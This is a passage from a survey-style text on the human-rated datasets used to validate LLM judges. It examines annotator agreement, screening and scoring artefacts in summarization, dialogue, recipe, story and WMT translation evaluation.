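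The negative values are more likely to come from the judges being too strict than from their having fluency backwards. The experts gave most summaries close to 5 for fluency. SummEval's summaries are all in lower case, and the instructions for both judges and annotators called for text without formatting problems. A judge that takes the instructions literally will give every summary a lower score, which lowers alpha but not a correlation. Narayanan's judge still had a correlation of 0.43 with the experts on fluency. The models could evidently distinguish better sentences from worse ones, because simple classifiers trained on their internal activations and some of the expert ratings reached an alpha of almost 0.6 on the rest.

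Studies also give LLM judges different instructions from those the annotators received. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* compared the fluency instructions in three papers that used LLM judges on SummEval. One paper gave no definition, one wrote its own, and the third used SummEval's definition but confused a lack of fluency with disfluency, a speech disorder. LLM judges also usually see one or two summaries at a time, while the annotators saw five. Such differences make it risky to compare SummEval scores across papers.

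### A crowd that agreed with the experts

The same gap did not appear in a German study from the same year. Iskender, Polzehl and Möller (2020), in *Best Practices for Crowd-based Evaluation of German Summarization*, collected ratings of 50 summaries of posts from a Deutsche Telekom customer forum. Twenty-four crowdworkers and two master's students in linguistics, who served as the experts, rated each summary on nine questions. The Spearman correlation between the two groups' average ratings ranged from 0.46, for the usefulness of the original forum posts, to 0.83, for structure and coherence. The lowest correlation among the questions about the summaries themselves was 0.58, for avoiding repetition.

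Screening may explain the difference from SummEval. Iskender and colleagues required crowdworkers to pass a German test and then a test with deliberately good and bad summaries, and they threw out any answer that took less than 90 seconds. SummEval's crowdworkers qualified on their past record, without a test of the task itself. The number of crowdworkers doesn't explain the difference, because SummEval had five, and Iskender and colleagues found that the correlation with the experts stopped improving much after five to eight, depending on the question.

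Still, the German summaries were short extracts from forum posts, and crowdworkers matched the experts better on most questions when the texts were short and easy to read. The experts also met to discuss their disagreements before finalizing their scores. The study covered only 50 summaries from one forum, so it can't isolate the reason for the better match, but it shows that crowdworkers can come close to experts when rating summaries.

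### NewsRoom uses the same words for other questions

NewsRoom, which JUDGE-BENCH also includes, is smaller than SummEval and has ratings only from crowdworkers. *Newsroom* (2018) introduced 1.3 million news articles with the publications' own summaries, and added human ratings to test seven summarization systems on 60 articles. Three crowdworkers rated each of the 420 summaries for informativeness, relevance, fluency and coherence.

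NewsRoom and SummEval use "relevance" for different qualities. NewsRoom's relevance question was "Are the details provided by the summary consistent with details in the article?", which SummEval calls consistency. SummEval's relevance is closer to NewsRoom's informativeness, which measures how well the summary captures the key points. An LLM judge prompted with only the word "relevance" will therefore rate the wrong quality on one of the two datasets. Averaging "relevance" scores across them also makes little sense.

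The seven systems differ a lot in quality, so they are easy to rank. Their average scores over the four questions range from 2.40 for a system that writes every word itself to 4.08 for copying the article's first three sentences. One system had access to the reference summary and joined together the passages that appeared in both the summary and the article. It had by far the best ROUGE scores, which are based on the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference, but people rated it below most of the others.

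### Counting facts instead of rating impressions

Some researchers have tried to avoid rating vague qualities by breaking the reference summary into content units, short statements that each contain one fact. Annotators mark which units a system's summary contains, and the score is the share of units present.

RealSumm, by Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, applies this to 25 systems on 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. One of the reference summaries reports that Bayern Munich beat Porto, and the researchers divided it into 13 units. Crowdworkers then looked for these in a summary by BART, a model released in 2019:

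| Content unit | Present in BART's summary |
|---|---|
| Bayern beat Porto | Yes |
| The score was 6–1 | Yes |
| The win was in the Champions League | Yes |
| The match was on Tuesday | Yes |
| Pep Guardiola manages Bayern | No |
| Bayern progressed in the competition | Yes |
| Bayern reached the semi-finals | No |
| The aggregate score was 7–4 | No |
| Thomas Müller scored his 27th Champions League goal | Yes |
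| Müller passed Mario Gomez | No |
| Müller is the competition's leading German scorer | Yes |
| Müller led the celebrations | No |
| He used a megaphone | No |

Seven of the 13 units are present, so the summary scores 7/13, or about 0.54. Even these yes-or-no questions need some judgment. A stricter annotator would give it 6/13, or 0.46, because BART's summary never states that Bayern progressed, and a team can win one match and still go out on aggregate. Only the reference's units count, so the summary gets no credit for naming the stadium or mentioning that the players celebrated with supporters, and a false statement would not lower its score.

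Four crowdworkers checked each summary. For every article, Bhandari and colleagues removed the worker who disagreed with the majority most often, which left 7,742 of 10,000 annotations, with an agreement (alpha) of 0.66. Agreement must have been lower before they removed these workers.

RoSE extends the approach to 28 systems and three collections: CNN/DailyMail, a second news collection and a set of chat conversations. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, wrote the units themselves and had crowdworkers who passed a qualification test check the summaries for them, with three workers per summary on the test sets. The dataset has about 22,000 annotated summaries and an alpha of 0.76. It uses 500 articles from each test set because real differences between systems often go undetected in smaller samples. For CNN/DailyMail, they calculated that 100 articles, the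 number in SummEval and RealSumm, gave about a 20% chance of detecting a difference between two systems one or two ROUGE points apart, and 500 gave about 50%.

This alpha measures agreement on whether a given unit is present, not on what the units should be. *QAPyramid* (2024) argues that different annotators write units with different content and of different sizes, which makes the scores hard to reproduce from scratch. This affects comparisons between systems less, because all systems are scored on the same units.

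Liu, Fabbri and colleagues also asked the same pool of crowdworkers for ordinary ratings from 1 to 5. Some ratings were of the summary alone, without the article. Others were of how well it covered the article, or of how similar it was to the reference. For four systems and the reference itself, the averages were:

| Summary by | Rating without the article | Rating with the article | Similarity to the reference | Share of units present |
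|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 3.58 | 3.52 | 2.93 | 0.37 |
| BRIO | 3.51 | 3.49 | 3.07 | 0.43 |
| T0 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 2.84 | 0.30 |
| GPT-3 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 2.74 | 0.27 |
| Human reference | 2.85 | 2.94 | – | – |

GPT-3 ranked first on general impressions and last on content units. Giving people the article barely changed their ratings, so such ratings may be a poor measure of coverage. Across 12 older systems, ratings with and without the article had a correlation of 0.93, and both rose strongly with summary length. The correlation between ratings with the article and unit scores, corrected for length, was −0.09. GPT-3 and BART summaries had the same average length, so length can't explain why people preferred GPT-3, but they may have liked its style.

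Unit counts measure how much of one reference a summary repeats, and SummEval's experts gave the CNN/DailyMail references low ratings, so the counts aren't necessarily the better measure of quality. GPT-3 wasn't trained on this collection, so it had less opportunity to learn which details the highlights usually include. A low unit score may just mean that it chose different but equally sensible details.

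The same caution applies to the finding that LLM judges did not beat ROUGE on RoSE, because ROUGE and the unit scores both measure overlap with the reference. On single news summaries, ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, had a Kendall's tau of 0.47 with the unit scores, compared with 0.27 for a judge based on GPT-4. The result is also weak evidence about current judges, since the GPT-4 version is from March 2023.

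### Summaries by current language models

The summaries in SummEval, RealSumm and RoSE come from systems that date from 2022 or earlier. Their faults include repeated words and garbled sentences, which current models rarely produce. An evaluator can do well on these datasets by recognizing bad writing, even if it can't find a missing fact in a polished summary.

Two newer datasets concentrate on content. *UniSumEval* (2024) labels faithfulness, completeness and conciseness in detail, on texts from several domains. Its crowdworkers, helped by an AI system, reached agreement comparable to that of expert linguists. Evaluators not based on language models were poor at detecting false statements made by language models, and unnecessary sentences were harder for evaluators to identify than errors or omissions. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*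 (2025) adds a second language and key facts chosen for each domain. BART, which had one of the highest relevance ratings in SummEval, scores 25 out of 100 for completeness in this dataset, compared with 55 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

AI systems assisted the annotators in both projects. This probably helps with long texts, but an LLM judge may then match the labels partly because a language model influenced them. The risk is greatest if the judge and the assistant make the same mistakes.

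Other researchers have used the same 1-to-5 ratings for different summaries. For *References Matter* (2025), three master's students in computational linguistics rated summaries of 48 documents on SummEval's four qualities. Each document had four summaries by language models and five by people, and the students usually rated the models' summaries higher. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite with newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. People ranked the human reference above a given model's summary 66% to 90% of the time. The references scored higher on informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT and Claude scored higher on coherence.

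Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues suspect that earlier studies favoured models because those studies asked for an overall preference, which mixes style with content. This can't explain the disagreement with *References Matter*, where the students rated each quality separately. The choice of documents and references probably matters, and the choice of annotators may too. For each of their five collections, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues had one expert rate 20 examples, and they admitted only crowdworkers whose ratings correlated at 0.65 or more with the expert's on every quality. Of 787 candidates, 167 passed. They later excluded annotators whose ratings diverged too far from the others'. Their alphas, from 0.70 to 0.84, are much higher than those of SummEval's crowdworkers, but the selection produced some of that agreement, and it may have favoured annotators who shared the expert's taste.

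The five models also served as judges and matched the human preference on 72% to 84% of pairs, depending on the judge and the quality being rated. Each document had one summary by a human and five by models, so a third of the pairs compared a human summary with a model's. A judge that could only distinguish human writing from machine writing would do well on many of those. Agreement on pairs of model summaries would be more informative for a developer choosing between models, but the published averages combine both kinds of pairs.

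An evaluator's performance also varies with the type of document. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) tested 14 automatic metrics on seven human-rated datasets from five domains. On patents, an LLM judge of coverage ordered the summaries exactly as people did (tau 1.0), while conventional metrics reached at most 0.74. A perfect tau is plausible only for a ranking of a few systems, so it doesn't mean the judge was right about every patent. Evaluators built to find factual errors did well on news, but not in the specialized domains. Good results on SummEval, which contains only news, therefore don't reliably predict how well an evaluator will do on patents.

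## Ratings of dialogue replies, recipes and stories

Annotators can check a summary against the article, but they usually have nothing to check a chat reply, recipe or story against, and many different texts would do equally well. They therefore rate impressions, such as whether a reply is interesting or an ending is surprising. They often disagree, but the apparent amount of disagreement also depends on which texts the dataset puts side by side.

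### Topical-Chat and Persona-Chat

Topical-Chat and Persona-Chat are large collections of conversations between people. In Topical-Chat the speakers work facts into the conversation, and in Persona-Chat each speaker plays a character with a short profile. In *USR*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) took 60 unfinished conversations from each collection and gathered possible next replies. Each Topical-Chat conversation got six replies, for a total of 360: the original speaker's reply, a new one by another person, and four from a single neural network with different settings for choosing words. Each Persona-Chat conversation got five, for a total of 300: two from people and three from older neural models.

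Six dialogue researchers did the rating, three per reply. They started with a trial round of five conversations each, then discussed the results and revised the instructions. Agreement here is the Spearman correlation between two annotators, averaged over all pairs of annotators:

| Attribute | Question | Scale | Agreement, Topical-Chat | Agreement, Persona-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | Is it clear what the speaker means? | 0–1 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
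| Natural | Would a person say this? | 1–3 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Maintains context | Does it continue the conversation? | 1–3 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Interesting | Is it dull or interesting? | 1–3 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Uses knowledge | Does it use the given fact or profile? | 0–1 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Overall quality | What is your overall impression? | 1–5 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Annotators had instructions to base the overall rating on their other five answers, so it isn't an independent opinion. A formula combining those five answers predicts it almost perfectly (Spearman 0.97). But the annotators weighted the attributes differently, with one caring most about naturalness and another paying more attention to the use of the given fact.

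The new human replies averaged 4.80 overall in both datasets, well above the original speakers' 4.25 and 4.36. Mehri and Eskenazi suggest that the new writers were trying to produce one good reply, while the original speakers were trying to have a good conversation. In Persona-Chat, 96% of the new replies used the profile, compared with only 56% of the originals. An evaluator that matches these ratings has learned what makes a good answer to the researchers' task, which is not always necessary for a good reply in ordinary conversation.

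Mehri and Eskenazi collected the ratings to test their own evaluator, USR. At item level, USR's Spearman correlation with overall quality was 0.42 on Topical-Chat, compared with 0.34 for the best word-overlap formula. At system level, its correlation was 1.0 on both datasets. However, they left the original replies out of these tests, so there were only five kinds of reply to rank in one dataset and four in the other, where a random ranking would be perfect one time in 24.

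### Where an alpha of 0.08 comes from

For the same Topical-Chat annotations, Bavaresco and colleagues report an alpha of only 0.08, and for Persona-Chat 0.33. Some of the difference may come from the choice of statistic, since alpha is lower when some annotators rate more strictly than others, but Spearman correlation is not. The two statistics can also be nearly equal, as in *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026), where ratings of conversations with recommender systems had an average Spearman correlation of 0.43 and an alpha of 0.44.

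The choice of replies is a more likely cause. JUDGE-BENCH lists 60 items for Topical-Chat, which would be one reply per conversation, and judging by its scores, people seem to have written all of them. Bavaresco and colleagues give the mean and standard deviation of each model's kappas on the two yes-or-no attributes, from which both kappas can be calculated. For all six models in the main results, one of the two is zero, within rounding, as it would be if all 60 replies had the same human label on that attribute. This could easily happen with the original human replies, 95% of which the annotators found understandable, but hardly with the machine replies, where the figure is only 48% to 60%. However, Bavaresco and colleagues describe the data as a mix of human and machine replies, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

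If it is right, one would expect low agreement. Much of the agreement on the full dataset comes from the obvious difference between human replies and poor machine ones. The average overall scores of the six kinds of reply have a variance of about 1.0. Suppose the individual ratings have a total variance of 2, and annotators are equally erratic on every kind of reply. The Pearson correlation between annotators for overall quality, which is 0.71, would then drop to 0.42 within a single kind. With a total variance of 1.5, it would drop to 0.14.

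GPT-4o's low score on Topical-Chat would then say almost nothing about whether it can spot a bad machine reply.

Removing outliers can also raise agreement artificially. For *Designing Precise and Robust Dialogue Response Evaluators* (2020), 185 crowdworkers gave 3,600 ratings, four per reply, with an alpha of 0.43. The researchers then removed 895 ratings as outliers, about one per reply, and alpha rose to 0.82. Removing the ratings that differ most from the others would raise alpha even if everyone had rated at random, so the 0.82 is poor evidence that the remaining ratings are reliable.

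### Recipes that nobody cooked

The recipe ratings in JUDGE-BENCH come from a study of how to split recipes into single steps, so that an assistant could guide a cook through them. In *From Sentence to Action*, Stein, Donatelli and Koller (2023) turned each sentence of a recipe into a graph of its meaning and split the graph into separate actions. A small language model then wrote an instruction for each action. One version of the model received only the graph, and another also received the previous instruction.

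The test set had one recipe for each of ten dishes, such as waffles and orange chicken. Participants saw the recipes in four versions: the original, the two models' versions, and a crude one that cut up the original sentences by grammatical rules. The original kept its order of steps, while the other three followed an order worked out by a program, so the order may explain some of the difference in ratings.

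Stein and colleagues recruited participants on Prolific, a website for paid studies, and paid £2.25 for about 15 minutes. Each participant rated two recipes in each version. Two extra recipes served as attention checks, one full of grammatical mistakes and one with its steps in random order, and the researchers dropped people who rated either too highly. That left 88 participants, or about 18 ratings per text. For each recipe, they said how far they agreed with six statements, from 1 (disagree completely) to 6 (agree completely):

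| Version | Grammar | Fluency | Verbosity | Structure | Success | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.25 | 5.13 | 5.30 | 5.28 | 5.14 | 5.06 |
| Model without context | 3.80 | 3.27 | 3.45 | 3.47 | 3.31 | 3.02 |
| Model with context | 3.62 | 3.02 | 3.15 | 3.20 | 3.01 | 2.74 |
| Cut up by rules | 2.88 | 2.58 | 3.26 | 3.33 | 3.40 | 2.76 |

(A high score for verbosity means that the recipe is concise.)

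The model with context scored better than the one without it on all six automatic metrics that Stein and colleagues used. Its BLEU score, for example, was 59.3, against 54.1. But people rated it significantly worse on verbosity, success and overall quality, and the differences on the other three questions were not significant. Stein and colleagues think its better automatic scores come from the comparison with a reference text and don't reflect better recipes.

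The waffle recipe shows that such formulas may barely penalize an important mistake. The original tells the cook to beat egg whites until stiff and fold them into the batter. The model with context wrote "Beat in egg whites until stiff". The extra "in" barely changes the overlap with the reference, but a cook who follows the instruction will add the egg whites to the batter too early, where they won't stiffen.

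It is hard to tell whether participants noticed such mistakes, because nobody cooked the recipes. For the success score, they rated the statement that the recipe, together with a list of ingredients, would enable the reader to prepare the dish, so their ratings are guesses. The crude version got the highest success score of the three altered versions, although its grammar was the worst and one of its steps reads "Until about combin." Perhaps participants trusted it because it kept most of the original wording. An evaluator that matches these success ratings can predict whether readers expect a recipe to work, which may differ from whether it does.

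JUDGE-BENCH lists 52 recipe items, but the study describes only ten test recipes in four versions each, which makes 40 items, or 42 with the attention checks. It is unclear where the other items come from, though thirteen recipes in four versions would make 52.

The wide gap between the originals and the rest also makes a high correlation easy to reach. Suppose people rate every original above every altered recipe, and a judge gives all the originals one score and all the others a lower one. If the originals make up a share $p$ of the texts, the Spearman correlation is about

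$$\rho = \sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

A quarter of the texts are original, so this comes to 0.75. GPT-4o's correlation on the recipes was 0.78, so it may have done little more than recognize which recipes a person had written. A judge that separated the two groups but ordered the recipes randomly within each would reach only 0.56. The other five models scored between 0.32 and 0.67 and may not have reliably told original recipes from altered ones. A correlation computed on the altered versions alone would be more informative.

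The same arithmetic applies to the full Topical-Chat data, where people wrote a third of the replies. A judge could reach a correlation of up to 0.82 by recognizing the human-written replies, which is higher than the roughly 0.74 that Han and Kim's five judges reached together.

*Losses that Cook* (Ottoborgo, Rege Cambrin and Garza, 2026), a newer recipe study, collected choices instead of ratings. Three annotators compared the outputs of a small Qwen3 model trained in two ways, using 64 recipes for pasta, rice and sandwiches. They judged ingredients, numbers, procedure and overall quality, and agreed fairly well (Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.69), probably partly because ingredients and quantities are easier to check than fluency. They preferred the new training method overall in 62% of cases and the old one in 11%. Ottoborgo and colleagues call the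 annotators experts, but also say they were unpaid volunteers from a convenience sample.

### HANNA and the six qualities of a story

The largest of these rating datasets for stories is HANNA, from *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (Chhun, Colombo and colleagues, 2022). It uses 96 prompts from WritingPrompts, a collection of one-sentence story ideas and the stories people wrote for them. Each prompt has one story written by a person and one from each of ten systems, for a total of 1,056 stories.

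Three crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated each story from 1 to 5 on six criteria. They saw the human story next to the one they were rating, to help them calibrate, as Karpinska and colleagues had recommended in earlier work on crowdworkers. They also had to name the first character the story mentioned, and Chhun and colleagues rejected any rating made in under 30 seconds. GPT-2, released in 2019, was among the two best systems:

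| Criterion | What it asks | Reliability of the average | Human stories | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | How well does the story match the prompt? | 0.48 | 4.17 | 2.81 |
| Coherence | How much does it make sense? | 0.29 | 4.43 | 3.29 |
| Empathy | How well did you understand the character's emotions? | 0.34 | 3.22 | 2.47 |
| Surprise | How surprising was the end? | 0.28 | 3.15 | 2.21 |
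| Engagement | How much did you engage with the story? | 0.46 | 3.88 | 2.86 |
| Complexity | How elaborate is the story? | 0.56 | 3.73 | 2.68 |

The reliability column gives an intraclass correlation, which has a maximum of 1 and estimates how well the average rating from three workers would match the average from three others. These values are low, and the standard formula gives even lower ones for a single worker, about 0.11 for surprise and 0.30 for complexity. Reaching a reliability of 0.80 would require averaging ratings from about 31 workers per story for surprise and 10 for complexity.

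Three people gave more than 78% of the ratings in HANNA, so the dataset mostly records their opinions, even though it comes from a crowdsourcing site. Having more workers rate each story would not necessarily have captured a wider range of tastes.

One prompt describes an afterlife in which an exterminator has to fight every animal he killed. The three workers gave the human story 5, 2 and 4 for coherence, and gave the same three scores to a machine story that contains the line "hell was a young man, and he was lying on his floor". Because the scores are tied, an evaluator that preferred the human story would get no credit for it at item level.

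Chhun and colleagues left the human stories out when they tested 72 automatic metrics, so their results don't have the problem that affected the recipe correlations. The best metric for each criterion had a Pearson correlation with human ratings of 0.80 to 0.96 at system level, but only 0.33 to 0.59 on single stories. For most criteria, even the system-level correlations became much worse when the researchers removed a few of the ten systems.

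### Dialogue by current models

The machine replies in Topical-Chat often make no sense, and current models rarely write replies like these. *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation* (2024) points out that questions about fluency and relevance no longer distinguish chatbots, because nearly all now write fluent and relevant replies.

*ComperDial* (2024) covers a wider range of systems than earlier datasets, with 10,395 replies by 97 conversational agents and two people. Its alpha is 0.56 for single replies and 0.62 for whole dialogues. A system-level correlation is much more meaningful with 99 sources than with four or five. But all 99 sources replied in the same 15 conversations, so their ranking might change with other topics.

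The most current of these dialogue sets is UPHELD, by Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*. Professional writers wrote conversations about everyday matters, such as choosing a phone or cancelling a subscription. Models including GPT-5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3 then wrote alternatives to the human turns. Five annotators judged each of about 30,700 alternatives next to the human original, without being told which was which. (The human version was always option A, so an attentive annotator might have worked it out.)

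Two of the three questions are about how similar the new turn is to the human one, in content and in style, so a low score on them doesn't necessarily mean the reply is bad. In one example, a user asks how to check whether a printer is the default. The model's answer is longer than the human one and gives more steps. An annotator gave it the lowest score for style but called it reasonable. The third question, a yes-or-no judgment of whether the reply is reasonable, is therefore more useful to developers who want to know whether a reply is good.

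Subasic and colleagues made that question yes-or-no after a paid pilot study in which annotators struggled to say which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable. Forcing them to choose added noise. The yes-or-no question should give more consistent labels, but it can't show which of two reasonable replies is better, a comparison that will often matter with current models. Single LLM judges matched the UPHELD ratings poorly. A trained combination of several judges improved the correlation by about 30%.

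### Stories by current models

In HANNA, people rated human stories about a point higher than those by the best system. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, found that this gap had disappeared. People rated 100 human stories from WritingPrompts and 100 stories by five language models on creativity and ten related qualities. For creativity, the human stories averaged 3.16 out of 5 and the models' stories 3.27. The models' stories scored significantly higher on authenticity and elaboration, and no other differences were significant.

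An LLM judge rated the same stories and gave every model-written story a 5 for creativity and for five other qualities, so no correlation with people's ratings can be computed for those six qualities on the model-written stories. Its scores for the human-written stories varied but correlated weakly at best with people's ratings, with a Kendall's tau of 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

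Tutone and colleagues call this a strong bias towards AI writing. Readers also rated the models' stories slightly higher on ten of the eleven qualities, so the judge mostly exaggerated a preference that readers shared. The gap in novelty scores was 0.70 points for the judge and 0.15 for readers. The judge also gave nearly everything top marks, and even the human stories averaged 4.90 for creativity. This is at least as serious a problem, because such scores can't help a developer choose between two models.

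Raters with more expertise don't necessarily agree more. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) reports that experts who applied a set of creative-writing tests to stories had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.41 overall, and between 0.27 and 0.66 on individual tests. Judgments by GPT-4 and two other models from the same period had near-zero correlations with the experts' judgments, and the experts' disagreement alone can't explain correlations that low.

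Some of the disagreement comes from differences in interpretation rather than error. For *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), three annotators marked the plot stages in each story and rated how well it worked, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. When the researchers asked for reasons, they found that annotators had often read the same story in different but defensible ways. Yet the average ratings put the human writers and three models in the same order on all four criteria.

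Other projects got more consistent labels by changing the task. For *RAVEL* (2026), 36 people with training in writing scored texts by language models, with two people scoring each text. Each annotator scored all nine texts written for the same instruction, which makes it easier to apply one standard. The two scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.87. For *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), screenwriters chose between the two stories in each of 500 pairs and explained their choices in writing. The researchers made the stories in each pair differ in qualities such as pacing or dialogue, which probably makes the choice easier.

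*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) is larger, with 2,480 test pairs of stories from Reddit and almost 44,000 training pairs. The best ready-made judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, matched the human preference in 73% of the test pairs, and evaluators trained on the training pairs matched it in 78%. The improvement shows that an evaluator can learn patterns in these preferences, but they are the preferences of Reddit's readers, and a publisher or a teacher may want something else from a story.

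## Errors marked in translations

Annotators can check a translation against its source text and mark the words that are wrong, whereas readers of a story can only report how it struck them. The best-known judgments of this kind come from WMT, a yearly conference on machine translation where research groups enter their systems and the organizers have people judge the output. WMT has replaced its annotation scheme several times, so its data show how labels change when annotators are asked a different question about much the same task.

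### From one score to marked errors

The oldest data that WMT (2026) lists for developers of evaluators, from 2008 to 2015, are rankings in which annotators put several translations in order. The later schemes give each translation a score of its own:

| Scheme | What annotators do | Score | Translations judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct assessment | Give one overall score | 0 to 100 | 2016–2024 |
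| Scalar rating | Choose a point on a short scale | 0 to 6 | 2020 |
| MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics) | Mark each error and choose its category and severity | Computed from the errors | 2020–2025 |
| ESA (Error Span Annotation) | Mark each error and its severity, then give an overall score | 0 to 100 | 2024–2025 |
| Contrastive ESA | The same, with several translations side by side | 0 to 100, in steps of 5 | 2026 |

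*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that translates the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian") as "I don't speak Spanish!" In direct assessment, an annotator would give this translation a low number, but nobody could tell from the number what was wrong.

In MQM, the annotator marks the errors. Suppose they mark "Spanish" as a major mistranslation, "I" as a minor one and the exclamation mark as a punctuation error. The standard weights, which Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, also use, are 5 for a major error, 1 for a minor error and 0.1 for punctuation:

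$$5 + 1 + 0.1 = 6.1$$

A lower score is better, and a translation without errors scores 0. An annotator who found the same errors but considered "I" a major one would arrive at 10.1, so the score depends heavily on how each annotator distinguishes major errors from minor ones.

In ESA, the annotator marks the same three errors as major or minor, without categorizing them, and then picks a score on a slider. The WMT guidance describes 0 as "broken", 33 as "flawed", 66 as "good" and 100 as "perfect". Lavie and colleagues give the example a score of 25. The score is not calculated from the marked errors; marking them mainly makes the annotator read closely before scoring.

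### The same translations judged again

Freitag, Foster and colleagues showed in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) that WMT's rankings depend on who judges the translations. Professional translators with access to the whole document used MQM to mark errors in human translations and in the output of leading WMT 2020 systems for English–German and Chinese–English. The resulting rankings differed substantially from WMT's.

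For German, the professionals ranked all three human translations above every machine system. In WMT's ranking, based on direct assessment, the same three were first, fourth and last among the ten entries that both rankings covered. The last was a deliberate paraphrase of another translation, and perhaps the WMT annotators mistook its unusual wording for errors.

This comparison changes both the annotators and the scheme. To separate these effects, Freitag and colleagues also had professional translators and crowdworkers rate the translations on the scale from 0 to 6. The professionals' ratings ranked the systems much as the MQM scores did, while the crowdworkers' ratings agreed less with MQM. At system level, changing the annotators therefore mattered more than changing the scheme. Professional translators may have better language skills, better pay and more patience than crowdworkers, and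 the study can't separate the effects of these differences.

Some automatic metrics also came closer to the MQM results than the crowdworkers did. If MQM is the better standard, an evaluator that disagrees with crowd labels may be right. JUDGE-BENCH uses the professionals' ratings from 0 to 6 as its WMT 2020 labels.

### Thirty-four seconds or six minutes

Even professional annotators may not work carefully. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, point out that annotators in recent studies spent a median of 34 seconds on each translation under ESA and 49 seconds under MQM. They also object that MQM has too many categories, with 36 subcategories in the core version alone, and only two severity levels.

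The RATE scheme has ten named error categories. Four concern meaning, such as omission and mistranslation, and six concern form, such as grammar and style. Annotators rate each error's severity from 1 (a native speaker might overlook it) to 5 (critical). They then score accuracy and fluency, each from 1 to 100. For comparison with MQM, severities 4 and 5 count as major errors and 2 and 3 as minor ones.

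Thirteen professional translators, who had passed a test and an interview, applied RATE to eight translations of each of 497 English–Russian passages from WMT 2024. A second group applied ESA to the same translations. These in-house annotators were native Russian speakers with advanced English, but they didn't need a translation degree.

| | WMT annotators, ESA | In-house annotators, ESA | Professional translators, RATE |
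|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per translation | 34 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Errors marked per translation | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Major errors | 0.22 | 1.68 | 1.74 |
| Minor errors | 0.43 | 1.66 | 2.59 |
| Distinct quality levels among the eight translations | 2 | 6 | 7 |

The first two groups used the same scheme, but the in-house annotators marked five times as many errors. Popov, Negodin and colleagues conclude that the choice of annotators may matter more than the scheme. However, the in-house annotators also saw all eight translations together and had extra examples in their instructions, which may explain part of the difference. The professionals found hardly any more major errors than the in-house group, so most of their extra time went into minor ones.

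More distinct quality levels show that a group's scores separate the systems consistently, but a consistent preference can still be wrong.

The RATE data also show that the scoring rule can change a translation's rank even when the same people judge it. The human translation ties for first with the best machine system (83.9 each) when the professionals' accuracy and fluency scores are averaged, but comes third when the errors they marked are counted using MQM weights. Popov, Negodin and colleagues read this as a sign that the best systems now surpass the human translation in accuracy but not in fluency. A developer who tests an evaluator against only one of these scores would not notice the difference in ranking.

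### Three translations on one screen

Most ESA annotators have seen one translation at a time. In 2026, WMT switched to contrastive ESA, in which annotators see three translations of a passage side by side. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested this format with professional translators on 97 English–Japanese passages, each translated by nine machine systems and a person.

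The paper tested two changes separately. In a small trial of one, annotators still saw one translation per screen but had clearer instructions, a tutorial and a scale in steps of five with a description for each range. The average difference between two annotators' scores for the same translation fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points. Annotators took slightly longer and marked more errors, 3.5 instead of 2.8 per passage. The paper also claims that the new version ranked the systems more consistently, but its figures show no gain (0.964 before and 0.962 after).

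The main trial varied the number of translations on the screen from one to four. Each annotator worked under all four conditions, on different documents, so differences between annotators should mostly cancel out.

| Translations shown | Time per passage | Difference between annotators | Errors marked | Score of human translation | Its rank among ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 seconds | 20.0 points | 1.9 | 75.5 | 5 |
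| 2 | 55.4 seconds | 19.0 points | 1.3 | 81.2 | 4–5 |
| 3 | 53.7 seconds | 17.0 points | 1.5 | 81.3 | 3 |
| 4 | 59.3 seconds | 19.0 points | 1.6 | 81.1 | 3 |

Showing three translations per screen saved 31% of the time and gave the best agreement between annotators. Part of the saving probably comes from annotators marking fewer errors, which is a drawback if the data will also be used to test error detection. The average score of the ten translations was also four points higher with three translations per screen than with one. Scores from contrastive ESA therefore can't simply be pooled with older ESA scores, although both run from 0 to 100.

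Seeing translations together could also bias the scores. Zouhar and colleagues found that a translation scored very slightly lower when a stronger one was on the screen, and that the order of the translations made little difference.

WMT's 2026 campaign used the scheme on a large scale. It planned to have people judge nearly every system entered, in 23 language pairs, with fewer annotations for weaker systems (WMT, 2026). *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the released data contain 102,060 annotation items and 561,481 marked errors in the output of 48 systems. Annotators called 49% of the errors major. If one item is a passage with its three translations, they marked about 1.8 errors per translation, nearly three times as many as WMT annotators marked in the 2024 English–Russian data. The scheme can't account for the whole difference, because the mix of languages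 and systems also changed.

In the 2026 data, only 19% of the combinations of a passage and a system have more than one annotation. The 2025 ESA data have two annotations for every translation, so they are better for estimating how much annotators agree.

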